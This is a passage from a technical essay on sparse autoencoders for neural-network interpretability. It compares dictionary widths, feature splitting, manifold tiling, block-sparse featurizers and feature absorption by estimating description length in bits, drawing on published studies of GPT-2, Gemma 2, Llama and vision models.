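Training doesn't follow this accounting. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) constructs data with exactly two clusters. Each sample is one of two opposite points in a 100-dimensional space, chosen by a coin toss, plus noise with variance 1 in every direction. Both points are at distance 2 from the origin. The obvious dictionary has two latents, one pointing at each cluster's centre.

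The researchers estimated the lowest loss such a pair can reach, using 100,000 samples and a search over the encoder's scale and bias. They compared it with the loss of 1,000 untrained latents. These were random vectors from the data distribution, rescaled for each penalty coefficient, with a negative bias so that each latent fired only on inputs that resembled it. The random latents had a lower sum of reconstruction error and L1 penalty at every coefficient up to about 7, beyond which the pair fires on fewer than 2% of inputs. More data wouldn't change this, because the construction doesn't depend on a training sample. Autoencoders the researchers trained with many latents also converged to solutions with many active latents.

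Shi and colleagues conclude from this example that a split can score better on the training objective even when the underlying features have no finer structure. That is right, but the 1,000 latents aren't just duplicates. Two latents along one axis can account for only 5 of the data's total variance of 104. The other 99 is noise, and a random latent reduces the squared error when it happens to resemble an input's noise.

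Makelov and colleagues measured only the error and the L1 penalty, but the codes can also be compared in bits. If the receiver needs accuracy finer than the noise, the 99 noise directions take $\tfrac12\log_2(1/\delta)$ bits each, and no code for such noise can take fewer. The names of the active latents may describe part of the noise, but not in fewer bits than the error term would, so the two-latent code is already within about one bit per input of the shortest possible message. If the receiver needs only accuracy coarser than the noise, the message can omit the noise, and the extra latents only add names.

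The result also depends on how the rule treats error. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare only dictionaries that meet the same error tolerance, and two latents cannot reduce the total squared error below 99. With a stricter tolerance, their rule would exclude the two-latent dictionary, while Fel and colleagues' rule would choose it.

Makelov and colleagues found similar splits in GPT-2. Their test sentences look like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the network should complete with "Mary". To do this, it has to track which name occurs twice and the order in which the names first appear. The order has only two possible values, but the trained autoencoders spread it over at least ten latents. According to Shi and colleagues, these latents fire on small, mostly separate sets of sentences with no evident meaning. If ten latents divided the sentences equally, naming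 the active one would take 3.3 bits with joint coding, whereas the order itself takes one bit. The extra 2.3 bits are worth sending only if the latents also describe something else the receiver needs. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that such latents have distinct roles.

Makelov and colleagues used their knowledge of each sentence to compute a compositional code for the same sentences. Its dictionary has about 500 vectors, with separate vectors for the name to be predicted, the repeated name and their order, and the sum of three vectors approximates an activation. The sentences allow about 93,000 combinations, so specifying one takes 16.5 bits, and no amplitudes are needed. Their trained autoencoders had 1,024 latents, and for almost every part of the network they examined, fewer than 25 were active on an average sentence. Each active latent takes 10 bits to identify and 7 bits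 for its amplitude, which gives an upper bound of 425 bits for 25 latents.

These two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the autoencoders are trained to reproduce everything in the activation, while the three vectors reproduce only what the task requires. But replacing activations with sums of these vectors preserved the network's performance well, and the vectors gave better control over its output than the trained latents did. For a receiver who needs only the task-relevant content, the three vectors give a far shorter description than the trained dictionary.

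The trained latents often resembled neither parts nor clean subdivisions. Makelov and colleagues think they come closest to a code in which each latent covers a small group of names and the groups overlap. With one latent for each of their 216 names, encoding a name takes about 9.2 bits under separate coding. If each latent covers two names and each name belongs to two latents, there are still 216 latents, but two fire at a time and encoding a name takes 16.4 bits. The overlapping code is longer by every measure, so choosing the shortest description would rule it out.

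### Base64 and the letter "P"

The splits that Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer model look more useful. They compared dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents. The narrowest had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The middle one had three, and the widest had many more. Of the middle one's three, one fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The researchers couldn't explain the third until they decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text.

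Using three base64 latents instead of one adds at most about 1.6 bits per firing, but the extra bits convey a distinction that affects the network's predictions. The latent for digits makes another digit less likely as the next token, because two adjacent digits would usually have formed a single token. Whether the split shortens the description depends on the measure of accuracy. A small change in the activation can greatly affect the next-token prediction, so a tolerance on the network's predictions could justify a split that a tolerance on squared error would not.

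Single letters gave a similar result. Some latents in the narrow dictionary fired on only one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word, and apparently on every instance of it. This seemed odd to Bricken and colleagues, because the network can use the identity of a single token without the layer they were studying. In wider dictionaries, they found many "P" latents for different contexts, each with its own effect on the output. They concluded that the narrow dictionary had merged these into one. One of the wide dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the". The general latent for "the" in mathematical prose made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next, while a finer one for machine learning did the same for "dataset" and "classifier".

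Splitting a latent for "the" into a hundred equally common versions would add 6.6 bits per firing. Bricken and colleagues didn't measure how much error any particular split removed, so we can't tell which splits reduced error enough to justify their extra bits. They do report that, with the same penalty coefficient, reconstructions from 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the layer's contribution to the network's predictions, measured by the loss, while those from 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. Some of that gain may come from latents for things the narrower dictionary had missed, rather than from splitting.

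The researchers conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would reach a final set of "true features", with similar ones forming tight clusters of directions. A narrow dictionary would cover each cluster with a few less specific latents. They suggest that the exact number of latents then matters less, because a narrow dictionary still summarizes the features. Description length makes this idea more precise, since the summary is the shorter description when the tolerance is loose, and a tighter tolerance justifies the subdivisions. The conjecture assumes that splitting eventually stops, which may not hold for features that vary continuously. The observed pattern was also messier than repeated subdivision, because latents merged as well as split between one width and the next.

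### Upper-case and lower-case "L"

Chanin and colleagues devised a way to count splits when the concept is known in advance. They used the first letter of a word as the concept and examined public dictionaries for Gemma 2 with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. In one dictionary, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with lower-case "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with upper-case "L".

Their test uses a k-sparse probe, a simple classifier that sees only $k$ latents:

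1. Train a linear classifier for the letter on all latents, with a penalty that favours small weights, and keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights.
2. Train a new classifier on those $k$ latents alone, and compute its F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the words with the letter and raises few false alarms.
3. Increase $k$ by one and repeat. If the F1 score rises by more than 0.03, count the added latent as part of a split.

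Adding the second latent to the first raised the score sharply for "L" but barely changed it for "N". The researchers chose the threshold of 0.03 after looking at cases like "L", where the score rose by between 0.05 and 0.1. Across the dictionaries they tested, those with a lower L0 had more splits per letter.

They measured F1 scores and L0, but not description length. The test can establish that several latents share a concept. It can't distinguish a useful subdivision from a duplicate, because the classifier never sees the reconstruction error. (It also ignores latents for single words that have absorbed the letter's direction, which Chanin and colleagues count separately.)

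Splitting the "L" latent into upper and lower case adds at most about one bit per firing, and less if one case is much more common than the other. The receiver then also learns whether the letter is a capital. But capitals occur with the other 25 letters too, so if the network has a general direction for them, "upper-case L" is a composed latent. Coding letter and case separately would take 28 directions (26 letters and 2 cases) instead of 52, but two would be active on each word. This may explain why the sparser dictionaries had more splits. When few latents can fire, using one for both letter and case leaves another free for something else.

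### New latents and finer versions of old ones

Some latents in a wider dictionary may describe things that the narrow dictionary left out, rather than split its existing latents. Leask and colleagues separate the two kinds by stitching, which moves latents from the wide dictionary into the narrow one and measures the change in reconstruction error. A transferred latent adds information if it lowers the error, whereas a rise in error means the enlarged dictionary is adding the same direction twice.

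Testing every set of latents would take too long, so the researchers matched each latent in the wide dictionary to the latent in the narrow one with the most similar direction. For GPT-2, latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to lower the error when transferred, and the researchers call these novel latents. Those above 0.7 tended to raise the error, and they call these reconstruction latents. The threshold for Gemma 2 was 0.4. The researchers chose both thresholds after looking at the data.

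A reconstruction latent has to replace latents in the narrow dictionary. The researchers linked every pair of latents above the threshold and swapped each linked group as a whole, removing the narrow dictionary's latents and inserting the wide one's. By adding novel latents and then swapping groups, they moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288. Adding latents raised L0, and swapping lowered it on average. The main text reports that both steps improved reconstruction on average, but a caption in the appendix says that swaps generally raised the error. Both can be true if a few swaps brought large improvements. Either way, most swaps seem to have helped by reducing the number of active latents rather than by improving accuracy.

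One of the novel latents in the wide dictionary, which has 1,536 latents, responds to the phrase "make sure". The narrow dictionary has no similar latent. Where this latent fires, the error is 3.29 for the narrow dictionary and 2.52 for the wide one. Elsewhere the errors are 2.70 and 2.23. At the strictest tolerance, where the sender must transmit the error in all 768 directions, the wide dictionary saves about 41 bits more per token on the "make sure" tokens than on the others. Naming an active latent and its amplitude takes 17.6 bits, so this latent seems to save more bits than it uses, although other latents that fire on the same tokens may account for some of the saving.

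Adding all the novel latents from the wide dictionary to the narrow one lowered the error by almost 10%. The complete wide dictionary's error is 18% lower than the narrow one's, so new information accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest comes from finer or better versions of what the narrow dictionary already represented.

Leask and colleagues measured error and L0, not description length, but the earlier estimate for two of their GPT-2 dictionaries extends to all eight, with the same assumptions about the error:

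| Width | L0 | Error | Bits for the latents (upper bound) | Bits added by the doubling | Bits saved on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 | | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 695 | 111 | 113 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 | 93 | 89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 858 | 70 | 82 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 | 46 | 61 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 926 | 22 | 52 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 | 32 | 52 |
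| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 | 78 | 33 |

On these assumptions, the dictionary with 49,152 latents gives the shortest description, about 75 bits per token less than the narrowest. Storing the dictionary itself adds only 1.8 bits per token at that width. When L0 stays near 43, doubling the width adds one bit per active latent. This shortens the total description if the error falls by at least 7.5%, but the last doubling lowers it by only 6%.

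The optimal dictionary width is very sensitive to the tolerance, though. If only half of the 768 directions had errors large enough to send, the savings in the last column would halve, and the narrowest dictionary would give the shortest description. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth for GPT-2.

It's also uncertain how many "novel" latents are due to width and how many to chance differences between training runs. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width and found that 94% of the latents had a close counterpart, so only 6% would look novel by chance, compared with 657 of 1,536 in the example above. Larger dictionaries may be less reproducible. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights,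 and found that only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. Stitching two such dictionaries would label many latents novel even though the dictionaries have the same width.

No single dictionary width works best for every use, either. Leask and colleagues tried to predict known properties of a text, such as its language or the sentiment of a review, from a single latent, and the best width varied between the eight datasets. In another test, they removed the latents most relevant to one category and checked whether a classifier for that category got worse while classifiers for the other categories did not. Scores on this test tended to fall as the dictionaries grew wider, with some exceptions.

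### Describing latents by their parts

Some reconstruction latents each resembled several latents in the narrow dictionary, which suggested that the wide dictionary was combining them. Leask and colleagues therefore trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-autoencoder, on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 autoencoder's dictionary. It had 2,304 latents of its own, called meta-latents, and approximated each direction with about four of them.

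Many of the meta-latents are interpretable. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital "E". The direction of a latent for the Android operating system breaks down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. In a broader test, a language model read descriptions of the meta-latents behind one latent and had to pick that latent's description from five. It was right in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% by chance.

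Leask and colleagues use these results to argue that latents in wide dictionaries can be divided into smaller parts. They didn't count bits, and the following inference goes beyond their paper. If a wide dictionary's directions are sums of a few parts, the sender can shorten the description of the whole dictionary by building each direction from known parts, as with "red triangle". The "Einstein" latent still fires alone on each token, so the message keeps the low L0 of a split dictionary, and the sender describes the reusable parts only once, in the dictionary. The same message can therefore contain both a split dictionary and a compositional one.

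How much this saves depends on how accurate the directions have to be. Sending the 49,152 directions one by one takes about 531 million bits under the formula of Fel and colleagues. Describing each direction by four meta-latents with 7-bit amplitudes takes 73 bits. The whole dictionary then takes about 28 million bits, including the meta-latents' own directions, which is a nineteenth as much. However, the meta-autoencoder explains only 55% of the variance of the directions, so the sender still has to transmit the rest if the receiver needs full accuracy.

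In that case, assuming the error shrinks evenly, knowing the parts saves about 450 of the 10,800 bits per direction, but naming them takes 73 bits. The net saving over the whole dictionary is 18 million bits, less than the 25 million needed to send the meta-latents at the same precision. Sending the meta-latents less precisely could turn this loss into a gain of under 1% of the total. So the published decomposition makes the dictionary much shorter to describe only if rough directions are good enough.

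The meta-latents closely resemble the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from an ordinary dictionary of comparable width and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. A receiver who already has the narrow dictionary could build the wide one from its latents, so the sender would not have to transmit the meta-latents. The full 18 million bits would then be saved, about 3% of the bits needed to send the wide dictionary.

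## Continuous features cut into many latents

The ten shades of red in the last example were separate values, so ten latents could describe them exactly. But a curve in an image can have any orientation from 0° to 360°, so a dictionary that divides orientation among several latents can always divide it further. The natural unit may then be a continuous range that takes up several dimensions, rather than a single direction or a set of discrete concepts. Researchers call the curve or surface that this range forms in activation space a manifold.

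### Slices of a circle

Suppose that a network represents the orientation $\theta$ as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ in a plane. Amplitudes can't be negative, so four latents, one for each end of the two axes, reconstruct every orientation exactly. Usually two of them fire, and the L1 penalty averages 1.27. More latents can lower it. With $n$ evenly spaced directions, of which only the two nearest fire, the best amplitudes give an average penalty of

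$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

This is 1.05 for eight latents and 1.006 for 24. It never reaches 1, so another latent always helps a little. Each of the 24 latents fires only on an arc of 30°, and together they cover the circle. Counting active latents gives a similar result. Fel and colleagues point out that L0 counts two latents for an exact description of a point in a plane, but only one for a rough description of a short arc.

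Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle, with an L1 penalty. The latents tiled the circle, and the loss kept falling slowly until there were dozens of latents on it. Michaud et al. doubt that the finer tilings are easier to interpret.

### How many latents one feature can use up

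Their main worry is that tiling a common feature may leave no latents for rare ones. They treat training as a problem of allocation. Feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$, the dictionary assigns it $n_i$ latents, and its loss when present is then $L_i(n_i)$. Training has to minimize

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $N$ is the width of the dictionary. If every feature is discrete and has a fixed strength, the first latent removes all the loss it can and a second one adds nothing. The best dictionary then has one latent for each of the $N$ most common features.

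For a manifold, the loss may keep falling with each extra latent. Michaud and colleagues assume that it falls as $n^{-\beta}$ and that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, extra slices soon stop being worthwhile, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

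$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide represents only five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this shortfall. In a simulation where only the most common feature was continuous and its loss fell slowly, a dictionary with 100 million latents represented 3 million features.

The model assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Absorption breaks the first assumption, as the paper acknowledges.

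Whether real autoencoders behave this way depends on two unknown exponents, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. To estimate $\alpha$, they ranked the latents in two public dictionaries for Gemma 2 by how often they fire, and found slopes of −0.74 and −0.57. They take this to suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these values correspond to an $\alpha$ of −0.26 and −0.43, which is in the harmless range. Both estimates are weak evidence, because latents may not fire as often as the features they represent occur.

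To measure $\beta$, the researchers trained autoencoders on spheres of various dimensions. On spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a $\beta$ of about 0.05. All these points had the same strength, but when the strength varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. They consider this the strongest argument against the worry, because features in real networks vary in strength.

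The plateau may be due to the encoder. A ReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a straight line (or a flat boundary in higher dimensions). If all curves have the same strength, they lie on a circle, and the line cuts off an arc of it. If the strength varies, a range of orientations forms a wedge, which a single line can't cut out. A latent that fires within 26° of its direction for curves of strength 0.5 would fire within 77° for curves of strength 2. TopK autoencoders choose latents by comparing them with each other, which can produce wedges, so they may not show the plateau. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU autoencoders and a variant with a firing threshold.

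The researchers also looked for tiling in trained dictionaries, where neighbouring slices should have nearly parallel directions. Few latents in the Gemma 2 dictionaries had a very close neighbour. In one of these dictionaries, the researchers examined the latents whose cosine similarity to a neighbour was above 0.97, and in each case the neighbour never fired. In a dictionary for the vision network InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours, though some could be duplicates. This test can detect only fine tilings, because a circle must be cut into about 25 slices before adjacent ones reach a similarity of 0.97. With seven slices, the similarity is only 0.62.

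### Years and weekdays in a language model

Coarser tilings do occur in language models. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where the activations for weekdays, years, temperatures and colours form smooth curves or surfaces. They trained five kinds of autoencoder on the layer and kept those that explained at least 85% of the variance. Latents specialized in particular weekdays. Most of the autoencoders had some latents that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that indicated the decade.

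The paper distinguishes three ways of representing a manifold. In "capture", a few latents span the subspace that contains it, and the same ones fire at every point. In "shattering", separate latents cover separate regions. "Dilution" is a mixture in which many partly redundant latents overlap. To find out which applied, the researchers picked the most useful latents for each manifold one at a time and measured how well they reconstructed it together, but didn't count bits. The fit kept improving well after the number of latents passed the manifold's number of dimensions, so they concluded that the Llama autoencoders represent manifolds by dilution.

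### The bits for a slice

Suppose every curve has strength 1 and the receiver tolerates an error of 1% of the variance. Describing a curve with a pair of axes takes two coordinates at 3.3 bits each under the formula of Fel and colleagues, or 6.6 bits in total. A tiling needs about 18 slices for the same accuracy, and identifying one takes 4.2 bits. The tiling takes fewer bits because the formula treats the coordinates as if they could fall anywhere in the plane, though they always lie on the circle. A sender who used this constraint could transmit the angle alone, which would take about as many bits as identifying the slice.

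If the strength varies so that both coordinates have bell-shaped distributions, the pair of axes becomes the shorter description. It still takes 6.6 bits, while the tiling needs about 26 slices and an amplitude, for a total of 7.4 bits.

For a single circle, neither code is much shorter on each input, but the tiling needs 18 dictionary directions instead of two. At the earlier figure of 10,800 bits per direction, the tiling at fixed strength saves enough bits to make up for its larger dictionary after about 70,000 firings. The comparison changes with more dimensions, just as it did with more factors for the coloured shapes. A feature that combines three independent angles would need about $18^3 \approx 5{,}800$ slices at this accuracy, but only six axes.

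### Blocks of directions

An ordinary sparse autoencoder cannot record which directions belong together. Fel and colleagues group them by dividing the dictionary into $G$ blocks of $b$ directions each. For each block, the encoder computes a vector of $b$ coordinates, which may be negative. The vector's length measures how strongly the block responds. In two of their three variants, the $k$ blocks with the longest vectors stay active and the rest are set to zero. All the directions in an active block contribute to the reconstruction, so in a block that represents curves, the length indicates that a curve is present and the coordinates indicate its orientation. With $b = 1$, the method becomes an autoencoder with single directions and signed amplitudes.

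The three variants differ in their constraints. The vanilla variant learns its encoder and decoder separately. The Grassmannian variant makes the directions in each block perpendicular and uses them for both encoding and decoding. The group lasso variant replaces the fixed number of active blocks with a penalty on their lengths. Fel, Kowal and Byun note in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that removing the ReLU mattered for all three.

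Blocks shorten the part of the message that says what fires. Take eight blocks of three directions, two of them active. The sender chooses one of $\binom{8}{2} = 28$ pairs, which takes 4.8 bits. If the same 24 directions were separate latents with six active, there would be $\binom{24}{6} = 134{,}596$ choices, which take 17.0 bits. In general, the comparison is between

$$\log_2\binom{G}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2\binom{Gb}{kb}$$

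Identifying which 16 of 4,096 four-direction blocks are active takes 148 bits, compared with 600 bits to identify which 64 of 16,384 separate latents are active. Both codes store the same number of directions and send 64 amplitudes.

This comparison assumes a sender who ignores which latents fire together. If four latents always fired as a group, a joint code could identify all four with the bits needed for one, and 64 active latents would again take 148 bits. The block builds that dependence into the dictionary's structure, so even a simple code is shorter. The comparison also doesn't apply to a clean tiling, which uses one latent per feature instead of $b$. It fits diluted dictionaries like those for Llama better, since several of their latents fire for the same feature.

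### Recovering known manifolds

Fel and colleagues first tested blocks on synthetic data with 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half were straight lines, and the rest were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Each of the 300,000 training samples was the sum of points from four features. For each feature, the researchers found the block whose firing best predicted its presence, then measured the share of variance in the feature's contribution that the block reconstructed ($R^2$). The three variants scored between 0.93 and 0.97. A standard TopK autoencoder scored about 0.53, and a calculation given the features present in each sample reached 0.99.

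The researchers scored the standard autoencoder on its best-fitting latents for each feature, using as many latents as the feature had dimensions. A circle was therefore scored on two latents, so an autoencoder that split it into 18 slices would do badly even if all 18 latents together reconstructed the circle well. The test measures whether an autoencoder represents each feature as one compact unit, and it uses data that match the assumptions behind blocks.

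In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) repeated the comparison with similar data. Their Grassmannian blocks had an average $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an autoencoder with the same number of parameters. (Fel and colleagues report the best result from a range of settings, which may explain their higher scores.) Grouping the autoencoder's latents after training raised its score to between 0.60 and 0.65. But when the features tended to occur together, the grouping methods scored only 0.41 to 0.59, while the blocks stayed at 0.77.

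Some manifolds still split between two blocks, usually into nearly perpendicular parts, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. When twice as many blocks could fire as there were features present, every feature split. A new selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. Features also merged, with up to three unrelated lines sharing a three-dimensional block.

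To prevent merging, Jerpelea and Ananthram gave the dictionary blocks of one, two and three dimensions. They tried four selection rules, including one inspired by description length that subtracts a penalty for each dimension. None sorted the features into blocks of the right size, even though the correct assignment would have had a lower loss than blocks of equal size. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that once a feature has settled in a block, moving it to another would raise the loss for too long.

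### The shortest description of DINOv3

Larger blocks always reconstruct better, so reconstruction can't determine the best block size. Fel and colleagues therefore used their four-term formula to count bits for 288 dictionaries trained on the final-layer activations of the vision model DINOv3. The dictionaries had 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, with 8 to 64 active and 1 to 32 dimensions per block. At a tolerance of 20% of the variance, Grassmannian blocks gave the shortest description when they had two to four dimensions. This held at every width and number of active blocks, though the best size fell slightly as the dictionary grew wider.

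The best block size differs between variants. For vanilla blocks it was one, two or three dimensions, so in some settings single directions did as well as larger blocks. The vanilla variant has an untied encoder, which makes it the closest to an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This suggests that the Grassmannian result overstates how much blocks would improve on an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Group lasso tolerated the largest blocks but left more error. Fel and colleagues caution that the minima are shallow and the grid is coarse, and trust only the direction of the effect.

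Fel and colleagues rotate each block's axes to make its coordinates uncorrelated before counting their bits, which removes some repetition. Correlations between different blocks don't reduce the bit count, so this doesn't help when separate latents describe one manifold.

The paper calls the bits for naming the blocks the most important term, but they can't explain the shape of its curves. Along each curve, the dimensions per block increase while the number of blocks and the number of active blocks stay fixed, so these bits don't change. Larger blocks add amplitudes and directions, so they can shorten the description only by reducing the error. The 452-bit saving in the example above appears only between points on different curves with equal numbers of directions and amplitudes.

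The result therefore depends on how the formula treats the error. The smooth version that Fel and colleagues use in their calculations adds half a bit for a direction whose error just meets the tolerance, or 384 bits over DINOv3's 768 dimensions, although the receiver needs no correction. If a larger block lowers an evenly spread error from 20% to 15% of the variance, this version adds 74 fewer bits for the error, enough to offset 37 more amplitudes at 2 bits each. Under the version that adds nothing below the tolerance, there would be no reduction.

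This is less of a concern at the stricter tolerances of 1% and 5%, where most of the error exceeds the tolerance, so the two versions nearly agree. Blocks still gave shorter descriptions there, so their advantage is probably not an artefact of the smooth formula, though the best size at the 20% tolerance could be.

The paper doesn't state how many activations share the dictionary. With 32,768 blocks, increasing each block from one dimension to three adds about 500 bits per activation if a million activations share the dictionary, but only about 7 if 100 million do.

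The researchers also measured how many of its available dimensions each block uses. The average stable rank, which is the ratio of the total variance to the variance in the strongest direction, was about three, even for blocks with 16 dimensions. They conclude that DINOv3's features are roughly three-dimensional. But by another of their measures, which gives weak directions more weight, vanilla and Grassmannian blocks with 16 dimensions used about ten. The estimate therefore depends on whether weak directions count as part of the feature.

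Some blocks correspond to physical quantities. Fel and colleagues rendered 3D models under a moving sun and found one block whose strength tracked the scene's brightness and another whose strength tracked the amount of cast shadow. Both responded the same way to different objects. But when Jerpelea and Ananthram trained blocks on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that links images with text, most of the features they tested spanned several blocks.

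### Curve detectors as one block

InceptionV1 is a useful check because researchers had already studied how it represents curves. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in its early layers that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. These neurons left gaps between orientations, and in 2024 Liv Gorton found sparse autoencoder latents that filled most of the gaps. Both the neurons and the latents divide the full circle of orientations among many units, but Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16-dimensional blocks on the same network and found one block that stayed active at every orientation.

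The block's contribution traces a more complex path than a circle. As the curve turns once, one part of the contribution goes around once, another twice and a third three times, accounting for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second part is the same for a curve and the same curve rotated by half a turn, which explains why some of the known neurons respond to both. To rule out an artefact, the researchers passed a plain circle with added noise through the same block. The second and third parts were several hundred times stronger in the real network than in this test.

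Each of these parts needs its own plane, so the three take six dimensions. A block of two to four dimensions, the best size for DINOv3, could not hold all three. The researchers didn't count bits for InceptionV1, where the shortest description might keep the whole manifold together or drop its weaker parts, depending on the tolerance.

### Blocks and language

Nobody seems to have repeated the bit count on a language model. Several groups have proposed units with more than one dimension for language models, and Fel and colleagues tested two of these methods on their synthetic data. The published versions scored 0.71 and 0.38. Changes that made them more like blocks raised the scores to 0.85 and 0.88.

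Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be the wrong assumption for language and video, where the structure may be hierarchical or change over time. The years in Llama could be such a case. The latents for the final digit recur in every decade, so ten digit latents and ten decade latents can cover a century, instead of 100 latents for individual years. A single block for the whole range would not show this division into reusable parts.

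## Feature absorption: a general latent with holes

Some features are hierarchical. For example, "short" never occurs without the more general feature "starts with S", whereas any final digit of a year can occur with any decade. In a hierarchy, the specific latent can absorb the general direction, which leaves a hole in the general latent, so that it fails to fire on the specific case. *Tree SAE* gives the example of a latent for female names that fires on every such name except "Lily". Composed latents add bits by making the dictionary larger. Because absorption leaves the number of latents unchanged, the dictionary's description length gives no reason to avoid it.

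### Four features in 50 dimensions

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in data whose features they knew. The data had four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1 when present. Feature 0 occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. The researchers trained an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million activations. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched a single feature, firing exactly when that feature was present and adding its direction to the reconstruction.

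The researchers then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0. They changed nothing else, so feature 1 still occurred on 5% of inputs. This made feature 0 a general feature and feature 1 a specific one. The general latent still added the direction of feature 0, but it no longer fired when feature 1 was present. The specific latent fired on every instance of feature 1 and added the directions of both features. The latents for features 2 and 3 did not change. A shortage of latents can't explain this result, because the autoencoder had one for each feature.

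### Why absorption lowers the penalty

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without affecting the reconstruction. Let $v_g$ and $v_s$ be the general and specific directions, and let $\eta$ be the share of the general direction that the specific latent takes over. The general latent's encoder weights are $v_g - \eta v_s$, and it adds $v_g$. The specific latent's encoder weights are $v_s$, and it adds $v_s + \eta v_g$. If only the general feature is present, the amplitudes are 1 and 0. If both are present, the amplitudes are $1-\eta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

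$$(1-\eta)\,v_g + (v_s + \eta v_g) = v_g + v_s$$

This is exact for every $\eta$. If the general feature occurs with probability $p$ and the specific one with probability $q$, the average penalty is

$$(p - q) + (2-\eta)\,q = p + (1-\eta)\,q$$

Each further step of absorption lowers it. At the toy model's rates, it falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

The proof has a gap, because the vector $v_s + \eta v_g$ is longer than 1 and training normally fixes every direction at length 1. With that constraint, full absorption lowers the penalty only to 0.271. The conclusion still holds, because the value of Jin and colleagues' formula, which accounts for the constraint, also falls at every step. The proof only compares dictionaries within one family, so it doesn't show that full absorption gives the best of all possible dictionaries.

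### Partial absorption

In further experiments, Chanin and colleagues relaxed the assumptions of the toy model. They first let the strength of the general feature vary, with a variance of 0.1. A fully absorbed latent has only one amplitude and can't follow this variation. Training found a compromise in which the general latent still fired alongside the specific one, but weakly:

| Strength of general feature | Strength of specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
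|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The specific latent supplies about 0.78 of the general direction, and the general latent supplies the rest. When the general feature's strength is below about 0.78, the general latent turns off completely.

In another experiment, the specific feature occurred without the general one in 5% of its cases. Absorption was weaker but still occurred. When both features were present, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1. When only the specific feature was present, the specific latent fired at 0.95, and its direction wrongly added about 0.29 of the general feature. Because such inputs were rare, the reduction in L1 penalty outweighed this error.

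However, absorption doesn't depend on the L1 penalty. The researchers also trained a BatchTopK autoencoder, which limits the average number of active latents, on 12 features. The general feature occurred on 40% of inputs, the specific one on 60% of those, and each of the others on 15%. An average input therefore had 2.14 features, but the autoencoder could use only two latents per input on average. Full absorption reduces the number needed to 1.90, which is within the limit, and the trained autoencoder showed clear absorption.

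### The word "short" in Gemma 2

Chanin and colleagues found a real example in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. In one dictionary for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with "S". Its F1 score as a classifier for that first letter is 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the network can spell the word and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, detects the letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

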